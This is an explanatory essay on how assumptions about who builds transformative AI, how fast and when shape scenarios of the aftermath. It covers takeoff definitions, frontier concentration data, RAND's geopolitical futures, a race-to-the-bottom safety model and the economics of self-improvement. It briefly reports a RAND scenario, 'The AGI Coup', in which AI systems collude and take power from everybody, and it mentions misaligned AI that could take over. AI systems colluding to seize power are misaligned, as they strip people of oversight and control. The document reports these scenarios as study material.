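# How assumptions about who builds transformative AI, how fast and when shape forecasts of the world afterwards

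## What these scenarios are and what they assume

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Philosophers, AI researchers and policy institutes have written a good deal about the world that might follow, including who would govern, how people would earn a living and whether humans would still be in charge. Much of this writing takes the form of scenarios, which are stories of how events could unfold from stated premises. Writers have to assume something about who builds the technology, how fast it improves and when it arrives, and these assumptions strongly affect the worlds they describe. Two writers who agree about what the technology can do may still describe very different worlds if only one of them assumes that a single company controls it in 2028.

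### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives a probability for a defined event. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for instance, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In 2047, people can check whether this has happened. Given enough forecasts from the same source, they can also check whether events rated at 50% happen about half the time.

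A scenario doesn't have to come with a probability, and a detailed one is usually unlikely to happen exactly as written. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The whole scenario then has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, even though each step was likely. So a scenario that turns out wrong may still have been careful work, and anyone who plans around a single detailed scenario is planning for something that probably won't happen.

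People write scenarios partly because forecasts of unprecedented events are weak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate anyone. (Language models drafted most of the study's text; RAND's staff directed and checked it.) The study recommends using forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is enough that the war is plausible, would matter a great deal and demands preparation. A probability alone also gives an official little to act on, since knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't reveal whether any particular policy would change that chance. A scenario includes causes, so the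 official can change one and ask what happens next.

The exercise is also useful to the writer. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) one year at a time, starting with 2022 and taking each year's events as given when he wrote the next. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging the story to reach it, as most authors do. He had to make a lot up, and reported that this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future."

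In practice, writers mix forecast and scenario. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story of the next few years of AI development. Its introduction describes the story as one of many possible futures but also gives predictive accuracy as the goal, so readers can fairly hold it to a forecaster's standard, at least loosely.

### Where the line falls

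The term "transformative AI" dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy used it to mean AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters have often defined that change numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at most of the cognitive tasks that matter.

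"AGI" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on society, and a more capable system isn't necessarily more transformative. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, defines transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society." Its examples require neither superintelligence nor a high grade of AGI. A totalitarian state might use AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable, or somebody might use AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone.

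Small changes in wording shift the forecast dates a lot. In the survey with the 2047 median, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which may explain some of the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap to how the survey framed the question.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines transformative AI to mark the point by which plans for AI need to have paid off. He counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers never intended), or once it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. This definition is vague, as readers have told him. Nobody has a test for whether an AI "could take over," people may argue about it for years, and the two thresholds might lie far apart.

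Ord grants all this but replies that the crisp alternatives measure the wrong thing. A forecaster who uses "AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs" ends up agonising over the last 1%, jobs that people may keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, and those jobs have no bearing on the deadline for making AI safe. He compares this to hikers climbing a mountain into cloud. They can't name the step at which they entered it, but it still made sense to rope themselves together beforehand.

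The vagueness matters little to a scenario writer if it only blurs the date by a year or two, but it matters much more if it confuses the date of an invention with the date of its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people build it into widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, and a scenario in which AI simply "arrives" in 2030 would not describe the fifteen years in between.

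### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. It starts at the arrival date, and its speed determines how long everyone has before superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Other writers use different numbers, but a workable convention is months for fast and years or decades for slow.

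In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, since $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$, so a slow takeoff would give the world a few years of startling growth as a warning. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from a more familiar rate to 100% a year without that warning.

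In later work for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked whether growth has ever sped up faster than "slow" in this sense. He looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one from 4000 to 3000 BC and most likely another from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The older case is uncertain because records from that period are sparse.

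"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name for Christiano's view that weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world before the strongest ones appear. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects *sooner*. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jumpy one. Comparing two scenarios therefore requires checking whether each uses "slow" to mean smooth or to mean taking more calendar time.

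### The same technology in 2028 and in 2045

Two scenarios can involve machines with the same abilities but different builders, dates and takeoff speeds. In one, a single American firm reaches the threshold in 2028 and takeoff lasts a few months. In the other, developers in many countries reach it in 2045, within a year or so of one another, and takeoff lasts a decade.

In the 2028 story, the firm's executives have power over the system, as do whichever parts of the US government can compel them. The president is still the one who took office in January 2025. By 2045, five more presidential elections have passed. Several governments, including the American one, have a capable developer inside their borders, and no single executive can withhold the technology from everybody else.

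The scenarios also differ in how easily others can copy the technology. In the 2028 scenario, a rival has to steal the firm's trained model or repeat the work, and may finish too late to matter if takeoff is already over. In the 2045 scenario, several developers already have the technology, and if one of them releases its model for download, anyone with enough hardware can run it. That makes it much harder for one group to dominate the rest, and also much harder to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

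A later arrival date gives institutions more time to change, but they could get stronger or weaker. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, people will have to rely on what already exists, including safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves and laws that legislators passed for other purposes. By 2045, there might be a treaty with inspectors and a tax system that governments rebuilt after years of rising unemployment, or war and neglect might have left less than there is today.

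These assumptions can be combined in other ways. A scenario could have one firm building transformative AI in 2045, or a dozen in 2028. But the assumptions affect one another, so a writer who picks a speed has partly picked the developers too. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed as separate from polarity, which is whether one developer ends up far ahead of the others, but it also connects the two. In a fast takeoff, the first developer to accelerate can quickly outpace the rest, while a slow takeoff gives the others time to catch up.

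### From Henry Adams to *AI 2027*

People were predicting when technology would transform the world before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to technology and thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable but said nobody could yet predict the process that would cause it. Ten years later he argued that human competition would drive it, because people have so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they will stop at nothing to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity would occur in the mid-2040s.

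Bostrom's 2014 book gave the idea more structure. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, his model has machine intelligence pass the human level and then reach a "crossover," after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but Miles Brundage's *superintelligence review* says he wanted readers to take fast and moderate takeoffs seriously. Christiano's 2018 essay was the main statement of the gradual view, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

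Kokotajlo's 2021 story is one of the few scenarios old enough to check against events. Scott Alexander did so in *Introducing AI 2027* and judged that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. The exceptions he lists include American chip restrictions on China, which came in late 2022 rather than 2024, and AI that could beat humans at the board game Diplomacy, which came in 2022 rather than 2025. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but the story supports his verdict on at least one important point. It has developers in 2025 losing interest in ever bigger models and making models run longer before answering, which is close to what happened. The political predictions were less accurate. The story has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election and the internet splitting by 2026 into four territories, each with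 its own regime of censorship and propaganda. The better record of the technical predictions is suggestive, but one story is a small sample.

That story stopped in 2026. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, continues to superintelligence and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown." The year in its title is early but plausible, though many readers took it for a firm prediction. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

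Institutes have also taken up the method. In 2024, RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI, and it published the results in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

All these scenarios assume that transformative AI will come. Fisher and Severini argue that people who accept this premise and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about history, specifically how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether progress will follow the same pattern as before. They think those who call the transformation inevitable need strong arguments. RAND's study largely assumes that present trends in investment and improvement will persist, but it concedes that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power,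 tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation could each bring on another "AI winter," the field's term for a period of stagnation.

### The frontier in 2026

The frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, has been changing faster than people can document it. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model, and Sarma and colleagues note that each briefly led capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the Anthropic model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI called its newest model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself." By October 2026 all of these models had successors. People now treat who builds AI and how fast as matters to negotiate as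 well as predict. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report urging the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade over development that might otherwise take one year.

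## How many developers reach the frontier, and in which countries

The concentration of AI development involves three separate questions: how many firms are at the frontier, how many countries they belong to, and who controls the finished systems, which could be a firm, a government or anyone with a copy. Scenario writers often treat these as a single scale, from one dominant project to many equal ones, even though answering one question doesn't answer the others.

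### Firms, countries and control

In the spring of 2026, several firms shared the frontier, and most of them were American. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Among Chinese firms, Moonshot scored 152 with Kimi K2.6, and Alibaba and Z.ai scored about 150. These scores are estimates, and the uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Moonshot overlap, so the exact order is less informative than the grouping.

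Economists often measure concentration by squaring each competitor's share and adding up the squares, so that a monopoly scores 1. If the four American firms held equal shares of the frontier, the score would be $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$ by firm but 1 by country, because all four are subject to the same government. Having several firms at the frontier is therefore some reason to worry less about one chief executive gaining too much power, but not about one president doing so.

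Models of similar ability can differ in who controls them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and Moonshot can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its best models on servers it controls and sells access, so it can cut off a customer or withdraw a model. If the world had only one developer and its models were open-weight, many people would still control copies of them.

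*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a RAND essay, sorts its futures by who is in control. In one, American companies lead, and their executives make the decisions with little government regulation. In another, the United States also leads, but the government makes the decisions. It becomes alarmed and seizes the computing resources, data centres, algorithms and talent, sharing them only with close allies. The other futures are a surprise Chinese breakthrough and a consortium of governments, companies and universities.

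The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted thought that China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI." Fourteen months later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), this and China's later lead in open-weight models ended America's uncontested leadership. The experts could reply that DeepSeek refined methods others had invented, which they had expected Chinese firms to do well. But a scenario writer who took their view to mean that only American firms would be at the frontier would have been wrong in little over a year.

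### Measuring how far behind the followers are

One way to measure concentration is to count the developers within a set number of months of the leader, though the count depends heavily on the cutoff. In April 2026, Meta reached a score that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in February, so it was about two months behind. Moonshot's score that month was lower than Google's five months earlier. Epoch AI's data therefore show at least four firms, all in one country, with a cutoff of three months. Extending the cutoff to a year adds Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which brings the number of countries to two.

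The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones indicates how long a developer can keep a new capability to itself before anyone can download a similar model. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about seven points on its index. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points.

The four-month and eight-point figures imply different lags. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At that pace, eight points is about eight months of progress. So a scenario writer who assumes that open models trail by four months is using the shorter of two plausible estimates.

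Tests of particular skills also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes lags of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026 and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October. Because the tests are different, these results don't prove that the gap has widened since May. They could equally mean that a general index hides weaknesses in open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports that reading. It compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private results may be biased in the other direction, because testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a poor hosting service can make a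 model look worse than it is.

The largest models need a rack of expensive chips to run, so not everyone who can download them can use them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A scenario about misuse by individuals should therefore probably use a lag closer to a year, while one about rival states can use the shorter figures.

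Share of computing power measures what developers put in. Outsiders can try to estimate it by counting chips, but it predicts capability only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though the Grok 4 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Computing power also matters after training, because a firm with more chips can run more copies of its model and more experiments. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether a fast follower could get most of the benefits of AI without ever leading, or would be unable to catch up for lack of chips.

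### What concentrates development and what spreads it

Cost is the most obvious reason for having few developers. Pavel and colleagues note in the 2025 report that Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single fiscal year, while a 2024 estimate of the US government's AI spending was $4.5 billion a year. Few organisations can compete at that scale. A popular model also brings in revenue and investment, which the firm spends on training the next one. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, while the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied. But Pavel and colleagues point out that if advanced AI doesn't make money, private firms may stop paying for it, and governments would have to step in.

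Chip supply also concentrates development. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and the rest of the supply chain runs through a handful of countries, most of them American allies. The United States can therefore use export controls to restrict a rival's access to chips, but only if its allies cooperate. A future government could tighten or drop these controls. They mainly affect how many countries reach the frontier, because they can hold back every Chinese developer at once without changing the number of American firms.

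In 2023, Pavel and several of the same colleagues had written that AI "lacks obvious inputs that could be regulated and controlled" and that computing power was widely available. By 2025, they were treating control over chips as a main way to influence how many developers there would be. A scenario set in 2045 that assumes chips will still be a bottleneck relies on a constraint that the same team hardly recognised in 2023.

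Secrecy helps a firm keep its lead. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Good security forces a rival to train its own model, and if the research is unpublished, the rival must also work out which methods succeed.

Ideas still spread between developers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Employees also take what they have learned to other companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became a frontier developer too. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a leader's model, a technique known as distillation, without access to its parameters.

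Falling prices help followers as well. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Cheaper methods lower the cost of matching last year's frontier much more reliably than the cost of reaching this year's. But they don't necessarily reduce the leader's advantage, because the leader can adopt them too and spend the savings on a more capable model.

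State programmes can raise or lower the number of developers. A government can bring its country into the race by funding a developer that private investors wouldn't support, or it can merge the developers it already has. In the 2023 essay, Washington takes over American AI, leaving a single American project. Other governments then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, so more countries join the race.

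The Government Office for Science expects these forces to produce a split market. It expects a few large technology companies to keep dominating frontier development toward 2030, perhaps more than they do now, and most of the gains to go to those companies, their investors and whoever controls key inputs such as chips. Behind the frontier, it expects AI to become a commodity, with capable models widely available and built into many products. This fits the evidence on costs and lags, since reaching a given capability a few months late costs much less than reaching it first.

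The office doesn't give probabilities for its five scenarios, but its assumptions about access and progress follow a pattern. Access to AI is widest in "Open Frontier," where technical progress slows down, and narrow in "Take-Off," where AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. This makes sense because followers catch up more easily with a leader who has slowed down. So a scenario writer who wants both very fast progress and widely distributed power has to explain how the followers keep up.

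### RAND's eight futures

The 2025 report by Pavel and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to connect the centralisation of AI development with geopolitics. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose the scenarios with the largest consequences, including unlikely ones, so the selection does not show which outcomes are most probable. Each scenario specifies how centralised development is and who gains from it.

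| Who gains | Several actors in a close race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

"The New '90s" takes its name from the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI is better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government decides that distributing it widely is too dangerous and takes direct control of development. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, perhaps because export controls keep them from getting chips or good security prevents theft.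 The United States then decides who else may use the technology and on what terms.

"The New '90s" requires a longer lead than anyone has measured recently. In October's cyber tests, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. That gap would have to roughly double and stay that wide. This could happen if chip restrictions become more limiting as training runs grow, but a writer would need to state that assumption.

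In "Cold War 2," AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can afford it, but American attempts to hold China back fail and the two countries develop roughly equal systems. They deploy autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons around Taiwan and the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war. Each tries to lock other countries into using its technology, and they share little information about safety. RAND counts this future as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear military and economic edge, even though China doesn't overtake it.

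"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that wrecks critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The US and China both sign the treaty but cheat on it. Inspectors can't see everything, so each country looks for indirect evidence that the other is cheating, such as a series of scientific breakthroughs or unexplained economic growth. The treaty slows development a great deal but doesn't end it, even though the scenario is in the table's bottom row. In the version the interviewees discussed, strict regulation had stopped progress altogether.

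Both the treaty and "Cold War 2" assume that AGI stays expensive. If it becomes cheap, the result is closer to "The Wild Frontier," in which companies, criminals and political radicals all have AGI and no treaty between two governments can restrain them. So the cost of development determines which of these futures are possible before diplomacy begins. Pavel and colleagues make the same point when they warn that their two axes aren't fully independent.

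Their centralisation axis also mixes up firms, countries and control. "The New '90s" counts as a one-actor future, but in it companies large and small develop AGI under one government. "The AGI Coup" is also in the one-actor column, though it starts with several companies racing one another. Its outcome is unified because their AI systems collude and take power from everybody. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't show whether competition between firms makes the world safer.

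### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled how the number of competitors affects safety. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

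A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe AI, $1 - e$ if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The enmity $e$ is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When $\mu$ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little.

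Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same $s$, so each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, which makes the gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The price is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or $\varepsilon/n$. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the price, which happens at

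$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if that fraction is above 1. The probability of disaster is $1 - s$. More teams make it worse because each has less to lose. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning bears the cost of its own recklessness less often than a team with a one-in-two chance.

Armstrong and colleagues then model teams that know only their own capability, followed by teams that know every team's capability. The following probabilities of disaster come from setting $\mu = 2$ in their formulas.

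| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. Doubling the enmity does too, except when there are only two teams and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case, both choose complete safety at either level of enmity. Surprisingly, more information also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, because that is its only way to win. When everyone's capability is public, the best team takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is. If the gap between them is $\Delta$ and the enmity is $e$, the best team chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

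This is a reason to count the developers within a few months of the leader rather than all developers. With full information, a close second competitor matters a lot more than a distant tenth, which changes nothing. Several American firms are within about four points of one another on a public index, which looks uncomfortably like the bad case of close competition.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. When the importance of skill ($\mu$) is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Sharing information can also reduce the risk if both enmity and the importance of skill are low. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams is more useful than splitting them in most situations.

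The percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows the real value of $\mu$ or $e$, and they depend on several assumptions. The most important is that the race ends when the first team finishes, and that team takes everything. This fits a very fast takeoff better than a slow one, in which the runner-up's system would still matter. Another assumption is that the teams' capabilities are independent. In practice, published methods and employees moving between teams tend to make capabilities more similar, which would shrink the gap between the top two and, when everyone can see that gap, make the race more dangerous.

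The model also assumes that every precaution puts a team at a disadvantage. Readers in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that developers have some reason to make their systems safe, because an AI has to behave properly to be useful. This is a fair point about everyday reliability, which competition may improve because a company whose product deletes customers' files will lose customers. It applies less to the disasters that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, in which a system may work well for its customers until it does something irreversible. One reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that fined careless teams would change the result directly, but only for teams within its jurisdiction, so the number of countries would matter again.

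The model leaves out what a successful winner does next, so the losers get $1 - e$ whether the winner shares the technology with everyone or uses it to rule them. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety, so monopoly is ideal by the model's standard, though people who worry about concentrated power reject that standard.

### One holder of power or many racers

They worry that whoever controls the only advanced AI could dominate everybody else, and that the usual checks on rulers would stop working. "Authoritarian Advantage," another of RAND's futures, describes part of how this could happen. Dictators have always had trouble getting honest advice, because subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and have needed many people to watch everyone else. A loyal, truthful AI could solve both problems. A democratic government with sole control of such systems would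 have the same tools as a Chinese one, and its citizens would have to trust it not to use them.

A monopoly may also be dangerous before it is complete. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing," China sees the American lead growing, fears falling behind permanently and considers force, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 while under American sanctions. They add that such a war could start over what leaders believe AGI will do, even if they are wrong. RAND's crisis exercises offer some evidence that such beliefs matter. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

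Those who prefer few developers reply that each additional one adds another chance of catastrophe, even without a race. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, independently of the rest. The yearly risk is then about 3% with three developers and about 39% ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) with fifty. In the larger group, a careful developer can't reduce the total much by being more careful, because most of the risk comes from the others. A small group is also easier to inspect, and its members could conceivably all sign the same agreement.

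Defenders of wide distribution answer that the other developers can also limit the damage. In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads," widespread AI gives ordinary organisations cheap tools against cyberattacks, and the balance between attack and defence holds. With only one developer, nobody else can compensate for its mistakes, and if its AI is misaligned, no comparable system exists to oppose it.

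Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Pavel and colleagues assume different answers in different scenarios. The coalition's world stays stable because neither side has the advantage, while in "The New '90s" the government takes control because attackers have it. An Epoch AI report from October 2026 offers a small piece of evidence. Researchers gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. This favours attackers, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But the fixes already existed, so defenders could close this gap by delivering them sooner. The result is weak evidence about biological weapons, where there may be no equivalent of a software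 update.

Reducing the field to two countries doesn't remove the problem of racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. The outcome gets worse when the model adds powerful new weapons, the option of a first strike, or repeated play, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. It improves only when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as accidents or the spread of AGI to others, which give each country its own reason to hold back.

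In Perry World House's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The contributors as a group consider whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If it lies in the ambiguous period, shortening that period could help, and Kreps's title, "Racing Toward Clarity," suggests that this is her reasoning. The result from Armstrong and colleagues points the other way, since clarity about who is ahead usually makes their teams less careful. But those teams are only trying to finish first, while governments may go to war if they misjudge each other's strength.

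*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States stop organising its policy around either winning the race or slowing it down. It would prioritise measures that prevent a strategic disaster whichever way development goes and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. Following that advice doesn't require knowing how many developers there will be, but a government would still have to decide how to divide its spending between guarding against one powerful rival and guarding against thousands of people with a downloaded model.

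## How fast progress runs before and after the threshold

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues best fits a very fast takeoff, but rapid AI progress before the threshold doesn't guarantee one. A scenario involves at least three speeds: how fast AI progresses before the threshold, how fast it progresses afterwards, and how fast the economy changes. Any of these can be high while the others are low.

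Suppose AI companies build a system in 2028 that can do their researchers' jobs. It might reach superintelligence within months, or it might find the easy improvements and then stall until the companies build more data centres. In both cases, a hospital that needs ten years to replace its records system could look much the same in 2030. So a scenario writer with good evidence of rapid progress today still needs separate arguments for a fast takeoff and for a fast change in how people live and work.

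### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research.

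Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If $A$ doubles, the same model takes half the computing power. Research improves the software at the rate

$$\dot{A} = kL^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, twice the effort brings less than that. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves.

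Now let AI do the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to $A$. Replacing $L$ with $A$ and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate (with any constant of proportion absorbed into $k$):

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = kA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as the software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, and slows down if $\beta$ is larger. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.87 when $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. It is 1.15 when $\lambda-\beta = -0.2$, so each takes about 15% longer. The following figures assume the first doubling takes a year.

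| $\lambda-\beta$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

With $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period. The total is $1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.87)$, or about 7.7 times the first doubling time. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the equation has to stop holding before then.

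Accelerating growth can still be slow. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, so its efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. If the loop began at that pace with $\lambda-\beta = 0.2$, the whole explosion would take nearly five years, too long for a fast takeoff, which would take months. A decelerating loop that starts faster can stay ahead for a long time. With $\lambda-\beta = -0.2$ and a first doubling of one month, it completes ten doublings in 20 months, while an accelerating loop whose first doubling takes a year hasn't completed its second by then. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes progress that amplifies itself from progress that is rapid. Either can occur without the other, and AI research could start amplifying itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

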